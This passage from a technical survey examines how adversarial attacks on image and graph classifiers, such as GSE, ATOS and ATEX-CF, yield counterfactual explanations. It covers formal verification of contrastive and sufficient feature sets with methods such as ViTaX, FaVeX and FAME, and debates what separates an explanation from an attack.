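GSE and ATOS clearly need fewer pixels than the older grouped attacks. It is less clear which of the two is better, since GSE changed fewer pixels on the transformer. Heshmati and colleagues report that ATOS also touched fewer windows, but their window counts look unreliable. Four of the published averages are identical to the pixel counts, which is almost impossible when each changed pixel usually touches dozens of overlapping windows.

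The 100 percent success rates are less informative than they seem because Heshmati and colleagues relaxed an attack's settings whenever it failed on an image. A hard image therefore shows up as a larger set of pixels instead of a failure. The number of pixels also depends heavily on the network. GSE needed about 12,000 pixels to reach a random class on one ResNet but fewer than 3,000 to reach the least likely class on another.

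For ResNet50, the attack changes 12,014 pixels, or 13.4 percent of the photograph, in about 15 separate clusters. This is a much smaller area than an ordinary attack changes, but still a lot for a reader to interpret.

### Robust models and counterfactuals

On ordinary networks, the changes usually don't look like the target class. In one example from Heshmati and colleagues, ATOS changes a photograph of a chickadee until the network labels it "vacuum". The altered pixels lie partly on the bird, but nothing in the picture resembles a vacuum cleaner. Heshmati and colleagues conclude that these networks lack interpretability.

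Heshmati and colleagues therefore offer ATOS as a source of counterfactual explanations only for robust models, because an attack on these usually has to change the image visibly to reach another class. They attacked two of the most robust ImageNet networks available. They report that ATOS always reached its target and made changes that resembled the new class, whereas the older attacks sometimes failed or produced patterns without an obvious meaning. In one case, the untargeted version reached "snail" on both networks but altered the photograph differently for each, which they attribute to differences in what the networks have learned.

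The only evidence is pictures made from two photographs, with no table of success rates or pixel counts for robust models and no judgements from independent viewers. The idea is plausible, but two examples can't show how often it works.

GSE has been tested on a larger scale against a robust network, though not as a source of counterfactuals. On 10,000 ImageNet images and a ResNet50 trained to resist ℓ2 perturbations of size 3, it succeeded 98.5 percent of the time and changed about 14,000 pixels. Grouping does not make the required change small when the network is robust. The average ℓ2 norm was 13.9, compared with 3.5 for the hardest of the ten targets in the targeted tests on the ordinary ResNet50.

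### What the interpretability score measures

Xu and colleagues introduced a number, the interpretability score, to support their claim that grouped attacks explain more. Sadiku and colleagues and Heshmati and colleagues adopted it. Its starting point is a saliency map derived from JSMA, which multiplies the slope of z_t at each pixel by the size of the slope of z_y. Let B be the set of pixels whose value on this map exceeds a threshold, for instance the top 10 percent. Then:

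interpretability score = ‖δ_B‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂

Here δ_B is the part of the perturbation inside B. A score of 1 means the whole perturbation falls on pixels the map marks as sensitive.

Sadiku and colleagues found that three grouped attacks, GSE, StrAttack and FWnucl, scored higher than two attacks that limit the number of pixels without grouping them. GSE scored highest of the three, especially when B contained only the most sensitive pixels. In tests by Heshmati and colleagues, ATOS scored higher than StrAttack.

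But the map and the attack both come from the gradients of the same network. The map uses the gradients of z_y and z_t at the original image. The attack starts at the same image and follows the gradient of a loss built from z_y and z_t. The score measures how well the map and the attack agree, with no human judgement involved. If the network recognises a class by a faint texture that no person can see, both will pick out that texture and the score will be high.

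The score measures even that agreement imperfectly. The map counts only pixels where brightening raises z_t and lowers z_y, so it gives zero to any pixel that the attack should darken. Suppose that, in a linear classifier with two classes, the most efficient perturbation has half its squared size in pixels it brightens and half in pixels it darkens. Its score can't exceed √0.5, or about 0.71, although it follows the gradient perfectly.

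The square root in the norm also makes scores look high. A perturbation spread evenly over the image, with no relation to the map, scores 0.32 when B is the top 10 percent of pixels and 0.71 when B is the top half. A score is therefore hard to judge without a random perturbation's score for comparison.

Xu and colleagues also computed the score with a class activation map, which adds up the patterns detected by the network's last convolutional layer, weighted by their importance for a class. The map shows roughly where in the image the evidence for that class lies. Over 500 ImageNet examples, StrAttack scored 0.77 and Carlini and Wagner's attack scored 0.65. Measured by squared size, 59 percent of StrAttack's perturbation fell in the region for the original class, compared with 42 percent for the other attack. This is somewhat better evidence that grouped attacks concentrate on the object,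 because the map doesn't use the slopes of individual pixels, but it doesn't show that a person would understand the change.

### Simpler conversions

Some methods get an explanation from an attack more simply. AXAI, which Rahnama and Tseng used on the photograph of the convertible, runs an ordinary attack and then groups its changes by image segment, such as a door or a wheel, which makes the segments easy to name. But because the grouping comes after the attack, the segments with the most changes may not be enough by themselves to reach the new class. Xu and colleagues exposed the same weakness in ordinary perturbations by trimming them.

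CADEX runs a constrained attack on tabular data. EMAP trains a second network to output the minimal change for any input. Training takes time, but each new explanation then needs only a pass through that network instead of a separate search.

### Adding edges to a graph

Some inputs can't be changed by small amounts. In a graph, a connection between two nodes, called an edge, either exists or doesn't. A graph neural network classifies each node partly from its neighbors. For example, it might use a scientific paper's text and the papers it cites to predict its subject. Most counterfactual methods for these networks look for existing edges whose removal would change the prediction.

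Removing edges can't explain a prediction that depends on a missing edge. *ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that approves a loan if the applicant has an income above 5 and more than three connections. Alice has an income of 6 but only three connections, so the model rejects her. Deleting connections makes her case worse, but adding one gets the loan approved.

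The number of possible additions makes the search difficult. In the largest network that Zhang and colleagues tested, which has 169,343 papers, each paper could gain an edge to almost any other. They use an existing attack, GOttack, to propose additions. GOttack looks for nodes whose position in the graph makes a new edge to them especially likely to cause an error. ATEX-CF then searches these proposals together with the existing edges near the node under study.

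Each candidate edge gets a number between −1 and 1. Above 0.5, the program adds the edge, and below −0.5 it removes it. It keeps at most five edits, usually, and adjusts the numbers by gradient descent on a loss with three parts:

- a prediction term, which applies only while the original prediction still stands;
- the number of edits;
- a plausibility term, which penalises large relative changes in a node's number of connections and changes in how tightly its neighbors are linked to one another.

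At the end, the program undoes the edits one at a time, starting with the least important, and stops when undoing another would restore the original prediction.

The plausibility term covers only the shape of the graph. Zhang and colleagues mention a link to a billionaire as an implausible way for Alice to get her loan, but the term doesn't account for who the new neighbor is. If the billionaire already has a thousand connections, one more barely changes the term. Someone who knows the field has to rule out such edges separately.

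ATEX-CF is untargeted because any change of class satisfies its prediction term. This makes no difference when there are only two classes, as in the loan example. In the largest network, where the classes are 40 subjects, the explanation would concern whichever other subject is easiest to reach.

Across six datasets and five measures, ATEX-CF had an average rank of 2.4 among ten methods, and the runner-up had 4.7. ATEX-CF was one of the slower methods. A test on Cora, a smaller citation network, shows the value of additions most directly. When additions and removals counted equally against the budget, ATEX-CF changed 70 percent of predictions, using 1.8 edits on average. When a single addition counted for more than the entire budget, leaving only removals, it changed 42 percent.

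### Compared with searching through sets

The main advantage of letting the attack choose the features is speed. GSE takes 4.4 seconds per ImageNet photograph on a ResNet50 when run in batches of 100. Fel and colleagues needed about half an hour per photograph for Greedy-AS. The hardware and settings differ, but most of the gap comes from the number of attacks each method runs.

However, the search may stop at a mediocre answer. Heshmati and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, ATOS settles at a stationary point, where no small adjustment gives a first-order improvement, but a completely different set of pixels might still be smaller. Greedy-AS doesn't guarantee the best set either, but it samples many combinations before selecting one.

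The attack also doesn't rank the features it leaves unchanged, which are only the ones this particular solution didn't need. If it reaches t by changing pixel c in the three-pixel classifier, a and b appear as irrelevant as a blank corner of the image, although changing them together would reach t with a smaller perturbation. Greedy-AS, by contrast, keeps adding features in order of importance, so a reader can see which ones come next.

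Greedy-AS also lets the user fix the size of the set in advance. With a penalty, the size depends on λ and the image, which makes it harder to compare explanations fairly. Finding the pixels the attack changes also doesn't replace the fixing test, which would require locking those pixels and running the attack again on the rest.

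## When can the answer be proved?

A successful attack proves that letting certain features change can make the model predict class t, because anyone can check the altered input. A failed attack doesn't prove that fixing certain features prevents the model from predicting t. That proof has to rule out infinitely many altered inputs, which requires a verifier.

Sparse attacks have the same limitation. When JSMA changes a classifier's answer from 7 to 9 by altering 32 pixels, the result proves that those changes are enough, but not that all of them were necessary.

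### Contrastive and sufficient sets

*Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) defines both claims exactly. Its definitions consider only altered inputs x′ within a distance ε of x.

- A feature set S is contrastive if at least one x′ that differs from x only in S gets a class other than y.
- A feature set S is sufficient if every x′ that agrees with x on S keeps the class y.

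A set is minimal if removing any one of its features makes it lose this property. Researchers in this field reserve the terms "contrastive explanation" and "abductive explanation" for minimal sets.

These definitions make the freeing and fixing tests pass-or-fail. S is contrastive if r(S) is at most ε, and sufficient if r(N∖S) is greater than ε. S is therefore sufficient exactly when the features outside it are not contrastive.

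Izza and Marques-Silva illustrate this with a classifier that has three features. It predicts class 1 if 4x₁ is at least x₂ + x₃ and x₁ lies strictly between 0 and 2. Otherwise it predicts class 0. The input is (1, 1, 1), so the prediction is class 1. They measure distance with the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the sizes of all the changes, and set ε to 1.

Lowering x₁ to 0 changes the prediction, so {1} is contrastive. If x₁ stays at 1, the prediction changes only when x₂ + x₃ exceeds 4. A total change of 1 can raise that sum only from 2 to 3, so {1} is also sufficient. Other limits give different sets for the same classifier and input:

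| Permitted change | Minimal contrastive sets | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 norm up to 1 | {1} | {1} |
| ℓ∞ norm up to 1.5 | {1} and {2, 3} | {1, 2} and {1, 3} |
| No limit | {1}, {2} and {3} | {1, 2, 3} |

If an adversarial example lies within ε, the features it changes form a contrastive set, though not necessarily a minimal one. Every contrastive set also has an adversarial example within ε that changes only features in that set. Marques-Silva (2024) states the equivalence in this form in *Logic-Based Explainability*. Izza and Marques-Silva make a slip in their version. They claim that, for any x′ within ε, if the features x′ changes are contrastive, some adversarial example is at least as close to x as x′ is. The definition guarantees only that some adversarial example lies within ε. In their own classifier, x′ = (0.9, 1, 1) changes only feature 1, which is contrastive,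 but no adversarial example lies within 0.1 of x.

### How the two kinds of set fit together

Every sufficient set contains at least one feature from every contrastive set. If a sufficient set and a contrastive set had no feature in common, an attack could change the prediction by altering the contrastive set while the sufficient set stayed fixed, which contradicts the definition of a sufficient set.

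Conversely, a set that contains a feature from every contrastive set, or "hits" them all, is sufficient. The features outside it include no complete contrastive set, so changing them can't alter the prediction. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore exactly the minimal sets that hit every minimal contrastive set, and the minimal contrastive sets are exactly the minimal sets that hit every minimal sufficient set. In the middle row of the table, a set that hits both {1} and {2, 3} must contain feature 1 and either feature 2 or feature 3.

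One input can have trillions of valid explanations. Suppose a two-class linear classifier has 100 features with equal weights, and an attack within ε must alter at least 10 of them to change the class. Any 10 features form a minimal contrastive set, so there are about 17 trillion such sets. Any 91 features form a minimal sufficient set. Proving that one of these sets is valid gives no reason to prefer it to the others.

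Minimal sets can also differ in size. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which {x₁} and {x₂, x₃} are both minimal sufficient sets for the same input. A search that finds {x₂, x₃} can't shorten it by dropping a feature, even though {x₁} alone is sufficient.

Izza and Marques-Silva address this problem by listing many sets and counting how often each pixel appears. For one traffic sign, the contrastive sets they found averaged 59 pixels and together covered only 160, so the sets overlapped heavily. They stopped at 100 sets per image, which took about four minutes on average for traffic signs and two hours for MNIST digits. The counts therefore describe the first sets the program found, which may not be typical.

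### Requiring the new class to be t

The definitions so far count a change to any class other than y. Marques-Silva's framework does not fix what counts as a changed output, so "the prediction is t" can replace "the prediction is not y". S is then contrastive for t if r_t(S) is at most ε, and sufficient against t if r_t(N∖S) is greater than ε. The hitting relation still holds, because a perturbation that reaches t is still allowed when more features can change.

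The sets themselves can change. For the linear classifier with four features and classes y, t and u described earlier, an ℓ2 limit of 2 gives:

| New class | Minimal contrastive sets | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|
| Any class except y | {1} and {2} | {1, 2} |
| Only t | {1} and {2, 4} | {1, 2} and {1, 4} |

Raising feature 2 alone produces u. Lowering feature 4 as well makes t reachable at a distance of 1.66. Fixing features 1 and 4 blocks t but doesn't protect the prediction of y, because raising feature 2 can still produce u. Ensuring that the prediction stays at y requires the untargeted guarantee.

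### Finding one minimal set

The simplest way to find a minimal contrastive set is to start with every feature free and fix them one at a time. If the verifier finds that the prediction can still change, the feature stays fixed; otherwise, the program frees it again. An image with 784 pixels takes 784 calls to the verifier.

Izza and Marques-Silva use binary search to skip features in groups. Suppose eight features are in a fixed order and the only minimal contrastive set is {3, 6}. The program looks for the shortest run of features, counted from the first, that can change the prediction when free. That run is 1 to 6, so feature 6 must belong to the set, and the program discards 7 and 8. It then keeps feature 6 free and looks for the shortest run among features 1 to 5 that works. It finds 1 to 3, so it keeps feature 3 and discards 4 and 5. Freeing features 3 and 6 alone can change the prediction,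 so the search ends.

For a set of k features out of m, this takes roughly k · log₂ m calls at most, which saves time only when the set is small. Izza and Marques-Silva also wrote a parallel version, SwiftCXp, that runs 30 processes and can confirm several necessary features at once. They tested both on MNIST and on GTSRB, a collection of traffic sign photographs, with a limit of four hours per image:

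| Network | ε (ℓ∞) | Average set size | Binary search | Parallel version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small dense | 0.08 | 67 | 75 s, 35% timed out | 91 s |
| MNIST, dense | 0.08 | 186 | 611 s, 20% timed out | 588 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.15 | 572 | all timed out | 933 s |
| GTSRB, dense | 0.15 | 216 | all timed out | 68 s |
| GTSRB, small convolutional | 0.008 | 130 | all timed out | 18 s |

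The parallel version finished on every image, but its sets for the convolutional MNIST network averaged 572 of the 784 pixels, far too many to read as an explanation. Such large sets are likely when ε is barely big enough for any attack to succeed, because an attack under an ℓ∞ limit then has to change nearly every pixel that helps.

Finding the smallest contrastive set is harder than finding a minimal one. One algorithm for this uses the fact that every contrastive set shares at least one feature with every sufficient set. It keeps a list of known sufficient sets, finds the smallest set that shares a feature with each of them, and uses the verifier to check whether that set is contrastive. If it is, no smaller one exists. If it isn't, the features outside it are sufficient, so the algorithm extracts a new minimal sufficient set from them, adds it to the list and repeats the search.

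### Bounds in place of attacks

Many verifiers work with ranges instead of individual inputs. They take a permitted range for every pixel and calculate, layer by layer, a range that must contain every score the network could produce. EVA, the method by Fel and colleagues, uses such ranges to bound the adversarial overlap, their name for the largest value of z_t − z_y that any permitted perturbation can produce:

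overlap ≤ (highest possible z_t) − (lowest possible z_y)

If the right-hand side is zero or less, t can't score higher than y. EVA scores a group of pixels by how far this bound falls when the group is fixed.

The bound can be too high because the highest z_t and the lowest z_y may come from different inputs. Suppose z_y = 3 + v and z_t = 2 + v, where the pixel value v ranges from −1 to 1. The score for y is always 1 higher, so v has no effect on the margin. But the highest z_t is 3 and the lowest z_y is 2, which gives a bound of 1. With v fixed at 0, the bound is −1. EVA's published formula therefore gives the pixel an importance of 2, although the pixel doesn't help explain why the model predicts y rather than t. A verifier that bounds the difference z_t − z_y directly can avoid this error.

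In Fel and colleagues' tests, looser bounds produced worse explanations. On MNIST, the loosest of four verifiers gave an average overlap bound of 4.58 and an insertion score of 0.588, compared with 1.55 and 0.736 for the tightest.

EVA covers every permitted perturbation, but its heat map doesn't prove that the highlighted pixels block t. That would require the bound to fall to zero or below once those pixels are fixed. Fel and colleagues do prove that EVA ranks the pixels changed by the closest adversarial perturbation ahead of all others, but their proof assumes that only one successful perturbation lies within the limit and that the bound equals the exact overlap.

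Their targeted maps explain several MNIST digits against each of the other classes. In the map of a 4 against a 9, adding ink in the red areas or removing it from the blue areas would increase the overlap with "9".

The verifiers were too slow for ImageNet or gave bounds that were too loose. Fel and colleagues instead sampled random perturbations, recorded the range of values they produced in a late layer, and verified only the rest of the network. Sampling can miss the extreme values, so EVA's ImageNet scores lack the guarantee.

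### ViTaX and its certificate

In safety work, the nearest wrong class may not be the one that matters. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, describe a network that correctly recognises a stop sign. The nearest other class is "no passing", but the dangerous mistake would be "60 kph". Their method, ViTaX, lets the user name the target class and works in three steps:

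1. It computes the gradient of z_t and ranks the features by the size of their slopes, ignoring the sign.
2. It frees the highest-ranked features, lets each change by up to ε, and asks a verifier whether the lowest possible z_y stays above the highest possible z_t.
3. It uses binary search to find the largest number of top-ranked features that passes this check.

In the paper's 16-feature example, the check fails for the top 16 and top 8, passes for the top 4, fails for the top 6 and passes for the top 5, so ViTaX returns those five features. An MNIST image needs only about ten calls to the verifier.

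ViTaX looks for the largest group of top-ranked features that does not let t overtake y, although Wang and colleagues describe the result as a minimal set of critical features. Suppose y leads t by 3, only z_t depends on the pixels, and its slopes for four pixels are 4, 3, 2 and 1. If each pixel can change by 0.4, the top pixel can raise z_t by 1.6, the top two by 2.8, and the top three by 3.6. ViTaX returns the top two, which fall just short of closing the gap. The top three would be a contrastive set because they can raise z_t by more than 3.

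The certificate therefore guarantees that t won't overtake y if the highlighted pixels change by up to ε and all the others stay fixed. Wang and colleagues call this a semifactual, or "even if", explanation. It doesn't show how to reach t, or that fixing the highlighted pixels would block t. The pixels that are sufficient against t are the ones ViTaX leaves unhighlighted.

The certificate also doesn't show that the highlighted pixels are important. In the example, the fourth pixel alone would pass the same check, as would any blank corner of an image that doesn't affect the network's output. The claim of importance depends on the gradient ranking, which uses only the slope of z_t. The ranking therefore misses pixels that lower z_y without affecting z_t and includes pixels that raise both equally.

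The size of the set also depends on the target class. With 7s as the original class, ViTaX could free an average of 11.5 percent of the pixels when the target was "9", but 24.4 percent when it was "6". It thus seems harder to make the network mistake a 7 for a 6 than for a 9, at least by changing the pixels with the steepest slopes. A larger ε shrinks the set. On one convolutional network, the average fell from 476 pixels at an ε of about 0.10 to 238 at about 0.22.

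The check compares only y and t, so a third class may still win. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and offer an optional condition that t must have a higher upper bound than every class except y. They left it out of their main experiments because it is often too strict. Their theorem includes it, but a small group of pixels can fail this condition while a larger group passes, so binary search may miss the larger group. Without the condition, freeing more pixels can only make the check harder to pass, so binary search is valid.

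### What the ViTaX scores compare

Wang and colleagues compared ViTaX with other methods on 100 correctly classified images from each dataset. The other methods included VeriX, a 2023 method by Min Wu, Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett that uses a verifier to find sufficient sets without a target, and TSA, a targeted attack that raises the score for t without making t the predicted class.

| Method and images | Fidelity | Robustness | Features in the set | Seconds per image |
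|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViTaX, MNIST | 0.56 | 0.97 | 121 | 11.9 |
| VeriX, MNIST | 0.16 | 0.99 | 472 | 699.9 |
| TSA, MNIST | 0.52 | 0.97 | 514 | 0.01 |
| ViTaX, GTSRB | 0.78 | 0.70 | 31 | 47.2 |
| VeriX, GTSRB | 0.10 | 0.93 | 765 | 1,536.3 |
| TSA, GTSRB | 0.10 | 0.92 | 621 | 0.02 |

Fidelity measures how much t gains when an attack changes the chosen features by up to ε, less a penalty for other classes that end up above t:

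fidelity = ( rise in z_t − total amount by which classes other than y and t exceed z_t ) / original z_y

ViTaX has a built-in advantage on this measure because it picks the features with the steepest slopes for z_t. VeriX is not given the target class, and it picks features to hold fixed, so a test that changes those features has little to do with what VeriX is designed to do.

The robustness test holds the chosen features fixed, randomly replaces others with values from images of class t, and counts how often the prediction does not become t. This favors VeriX, which fixed 765 features on GTSRB, while ViTaX fixed 31. These features are probably pixels, and each image has 784, so VeriX left almost none to replace. ViTaX's score of 0.70 is consistent with its certificate, which applies when the highlighted features change and the others stay fixed.

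The most useful comparison, which is missing, would be between ViTaX and its own gradient ranking cut off at the same length. ViTaX always returns the top of that ranking, so the two would contain the same pixels and get the same fidelity and robustness scores. The verifier only determines where to stop. The published pictures, such as one that highlights the gap at the top of a 4 when the target is 9, are therefore evidence more about the gradient than about verification.

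ViTaX succeeded more clearly on speed. It was 59 times faster than VeriX on MNIST and 33 times faster on GTSRB, mainly because it calls the verifier about ten times instead of once per feature. However, the networks were small. The GTSRB network had a single convolutional layer and was 85 percent accurate.

### Did the solver meet the theorem's conditions?

The ViTaX theorem assumes a verifier that is both sound (it never certifies a false claim) and complete (it certifies every true claim). Wang and colleagues list two verifiers in their setup, Approx-Star and CP-Star, but don't state which one produced the comparison above.

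Approx-Star is sound but incomplete. It calculates ranges that may be too wide, so it sometimes fails to certify a set that is safe. CP-Star comes from *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, and that title suggests its guarantee holds only with some probability. Neither method appears to satisfy the theorem.

The MNIST time of 11.9 seconds suggests that the solver was Approx-Star, because CP-Star took more than 50 seconds per image even on a smaller MNIST network. If so, the MNIST certificates are still valid, since a certificate needs only a sound verifier, but the sets may not be the largest that could be certified. The GTSRB time of 47 seconds doesn't show which solver was used.

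Wang and colleagues measured the effect on the smaller network, where they could also run an exact verifier:

| Verifier | Average number of features | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Star | 129.66 | 30.71 |
| Approx-Star | 111.46 | 2.04 |
| CP-Star | 130.28 | 52.18 |

Approx-Star stopped about 18 features too early on average. Wang and colleagues suggest that its conservative estimates may produce a smaller and more critical set, but the missing features are just ones it couldn't certify. The CP-Star result is more worrying because CP-Star averaged more features than the exact verifier. The exact verifier finds the largest set that passes, so if both were run on the same images, CP-Star accepted at least one set that should have failed.

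Wang and colleagues used CP-Star for all five of the more complex architectures they tested, including a ResNet with about 694,000 parameters. Each explanation took less than 70 seconds, but because they used CP-Star, these results don't show that ViTaX can produce proofs in the strict sense at that scale.

### Why exact proofs are slow

Verifying a ReLU network exactly is NP-hard. If n ReLUs can be on or off depending on which permitted input the network receives, the network can have up to 2ⁿ linear cases. Verifiers avoid checking most of these cases by calculating bounds first and splitting a ReLU into its two states only when the bounds are inconclusive. In the worst case, the work still grows exponentially with n.

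Some other classifiers are much easier. Marques-Silva lists several for which a fast algorithm finds one minimal set, including decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and monotone classifiers. In a decision tree, the algorithm frees a feature, then fixes it again if any path to a different output has become possible. For random forests and decision lists, the problem is hard in theory, but logic solvers can often solve it in practice. Neural networks took much longer to handle. Limiting the perturbations to a distance ε helped because researchers could then use existing robustness verifiers.

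De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, report that even with that limit, earlier methods could find provably minimal sufficient sets only for networks with about 20 to 60 ReLUs. They tried the standard approach on networks with about 230,000 ReLUs, allowing the verifier 60 seconds per query. After several hours per image, it had found no altered input that changed the prediction.

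### Faster methods, and what they give up

When a verifier runs out of time on a feature, the standard approach includes that feature in the explanation. De Palma and colleagues give an example with a small tumour classifier that has nine features. The program frees one feature at a time and keeps it free if the verifier proves that the prediction can't change. It ends with features 6, 7 and 9 in the sufficient set. The verifier found a change to feature 6 that alters the prediction, but it timed out on features 7 and 9. A reader who sees only this set can't tell which features matter and which were too hard to check.

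Their method, FaVeX, sorts features into three groups: those the verifier proves can vary safely, those for which it finds an altered input with a different class, and those it leaves unresolved. FaVeX also lets the unresolved features vary during later checks, which makes attacks more likely to succeed. In the tumour example, feature 7 remains unresolved, while features 6, 8 and 9 now have altered inputs that change the prediction. De Palma and colleagues report that this approach finds such inputs even in networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs. FaVeX also saves time by testing features in batches and reusing work from earlier checks.

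The asymmetry between success and failure still applies. The altered input for feature 8 proves that the prediction can change when feature 8, the safe features and the unresolved feature 7 are all free. It doesn't prove that feature 8 was necessary, because the verifier never ruled out an attack that kept feature 8 fixed.

FAME, by Boumazouza and colleagues, instead frees many features at once. Two features can each be harmless alone but change the prediction together, so FAME uses the verifier to compute a linear upper limit on how far each rival class could rise above y. This limit is a sum of maximum contributions, one from each feature. If the freed features' total stays within y's lead over every rival, freeing them together cannot change the prediction.

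Suppose there is one rival, y's lead is 3, and five features could reduce that lead by at most 0.2, 0.5, 1.0, 1.2 and 2.0. FAME can free the first four, which total 2.9, and the fifth alone is a sufficient set. With many classes, choosing the largest safe group is NP-hard, so FAME uses a greedy rule. It then recalculates the limits for the remaining features and repeats. A slower exact verifier can remove any unnecessary features at the end.

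Boumazouza and colleagues compared this full procedure with VeriX+, an improved version of VeriX:

| Network | VeriX+, features | FAME with VeriX+, features | VeriX+, seconds | FAME with VeriX+, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, dense | 280 | 224 | 13.9 | 13.7 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 | 114 | 56.7 | 33.8 |
| GTSRB, dense | 313 | 333 | 56.2 | 9.3 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 | 322 | 185.0 | 138.1 |

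The FAME paper reports that its method consistently produces smaller explanations, but its sets were larger on the dense GTSRB network. Without the final exact step, FAME took 5 to 9 seconds per image and returned sets of nearly the same size, except on the convolutional MNIST network, where they averaged 122 features instead of 114. Sets found without that step are still provably sufficient, but they may contain unnecessary features.

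The proofs cover only small changes. The limit was 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for GTSRB, so no pixel in a digit could change by more than 5% of the brightness range. A set that blocks every change this small might not block a larger one, such as a new pen stroke.

VeriX, FaVeX and FAME all guarantee that the predicted class y stays ahead of every other class. FAME's definitions allow other requirements, so it could require only that y stay ahead of the target class t. With only that lead to protect, the program could free features in order of their contributions, smallest first, to find the largest group that the linear limit certifies. The remaining features would be sufficient to keep y ahead of t, a guarantee that ViTaX doesn't give for the pixels it highlights. Boumazouza and colleagues didn't test this version.

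## Why do the features found often make no sense to a person?

A verifier can prove that changing certain pixels can switch a model's classification from "7" to "9", but those pixels may look like random specks to a person. This happens often with ordinary networks, as when ATOS altered an image of a chickadee so that it was classified as a "vacuum". But almost the same search, run on a loan application, can show a refused applicant that the loan would have been approved with a higher income.

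### One search with two names

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed the method behind much of the work on counterfactual explanations. They wanted to explain an automated decision to the person affected without describing how the model works inside. Their program looks for an altered input x′ that minimises:

λ · (score(x′) − s)² + d(x, x′)

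Here s is the desired score, such as the lowest score that gets a loan approved, and d measures the distance from the original input. The program solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the score is close enough to s.

Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack has almost the same form:

c · loss(x′, t) + d(x, x′)

| Part of the problem | Counterfactual explanation | Targeted attack |
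|---|---|---|
| Desired outcome | a chosen score | a chosen class t |
| Penalty for missing it | squared gap to the chosen score | a loss that reaches zero once the model predicts t |
| Distance | absolute changes, each divided by the feature's typical spread | usually ℓ0, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ |
| Balance between the two | λ | c |

Wachter and colleagues call an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name", but they see two differences. Their distance measure adds up the absolute changes to the features, which tends to leave most features unchanged and so keeps the explanation short. Most attacks instead spread small changes over many features. They also suspect that adversarial images lie slightly outside the space of real images, whereas a counterfactual should describe something that could exist.

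A table with readable columns can also produce nonsense. In one example, a small network predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score. For a Black student with an average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, a search looked for changes that would raise the predicted grade to the class average. Using squared ℓ2 distance, it raised the grade-point average to 3.5 and changed race, coded as 0 or 1, to −0.3. When race was restricted to 0 or 1, the search changed the student's race to white and raised the grade-point average to 5.3. Dividing each change by the column's spread gave a more realistic average of 3.4 and an exam score of 33.4, again with race changed to white.

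The last answer is at least possible, and it exposes a bias in the model. The first two have the same defect as an adversarial image, because they reach the desired output through values that no student has.

### What separates an explanation from an attack?

Suppose three different changes to an image of a 7 each make the model predict "9". The first adds white strokes that close the top of the figure into a loop, so a person also reads a 9. The second adds faint noise across the whole image, which a person doesn't notice. The third turns 32 scattered pixels white, as in the attacks by Papernot and colleagues, and a person sees the specks but still reads a 7.

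Wachter and colleagues' preference for few changes excludes the noise and keeps the strokes, but it also keeps the scattered pixels as explanations. Browne and Swift (2020) make this objection in *Semantics and explanation* with a more extreme case, an attack by Su and colleagues that usually needs to change only one visible pixel to make a network misclassify an image. The change explains nothing, although it could hardly involve fewer pixels. Browne and Swift also reject the idea that adversarial images are impossible, because some still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed.

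One answer is that searching for an explanation and searching for an adversarial example are formally equivalent, and the difference lies in what the input features mean. Income and age mean something to a loan applicant, but the redness of one pixel doesn't help anyone understand why an image was classified as a building. Proponents of this view suggest explaining image classifications through units inside the network instead. If one unit reliably responded to hubcaps, we could explain that a stronger response from it would have changed the label from "building" to "car". They concede that units with such clear meanings seemed to be the exception.

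Read strictly, this answer excludes too much. The pixels in the strokes are as meaningless on their own as those in the noise, yet a reader understands the loop they form. Meaning would have to belong to the whole pattern of changes, which a person would then have to judge. The law school example has the opposite problem, since all three of its columns have clear meanings.

Freiesleben (2020) argues in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly or not. He imagines a classifier that is always right. One could still search for the image closest to a particular 3 that this classifier labels a 9, and that image would really be a 9. Such a classifier has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two concepts can't be identical.

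A fourth possible criterion is whether a person can see the change. According to Grath and colleagues, whom Freiesleben cites, counterfactual explanations inform people about the changes, while adversarial examples aim to hide them. The four criteria sort the altered 7s as follows:

| What makes the result an explanation rather than an attack | Strokes forming a loop | Faint noise | Scattered white pixels |
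|---|---|---|---|
| Few features change | explanation | attack | explanation |
| Each input feature has a meaning | attack | attack | attack |
| The new prediction matches the true label | explanation | attack | attack |
| A person can see the change | explanation | attack | explanation |

Only the comparison with the true label sorts all three as most people would. (Freiesleben would allow a misclassified input to be a counterfactual too.) But some inputs have no true label. People may disagree about a figure halfway between a 7 and a 9, for example. The problem is worse for loans because, as Browne and Swift point out, when a bank lets a model decide, no independent fact determines whether the decision was correct. In Freiesleben's example of an attack on a loan model, an applicant claims to have two more pets than she does. Calling the approval a mistake assumes that someone has already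 decided who deserves a loan.

Freiesleben's definition of a counterfactual causes another difficulty. It requires the closest input with a different prediction, because a search that goes farther than necessary can also change irrelevant features. If the search changed an applicant's gender, gender would look like a reason for the refusal even if the model ignored it. But under the ℓ2 norm, the faint noise is usually a smaller change than the strokes. The noisy 7 would then be closer to qualifying as the counterfactual, and the definition would rule out the image with the loop. Freiesleben accepts that the distance measure may be at fault in such cases, so the problem is again how to choose one.

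*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes how, in practice, a search for a counterfactual photograph can turn into an adversarial attack. The classifier assigns the altered photograph to the requested class, and the photograph stays close to the original, so it meets both mathematical requirements for a counterfactual. But it doesn't look like a plausible member of that class.

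### How similar are the results?

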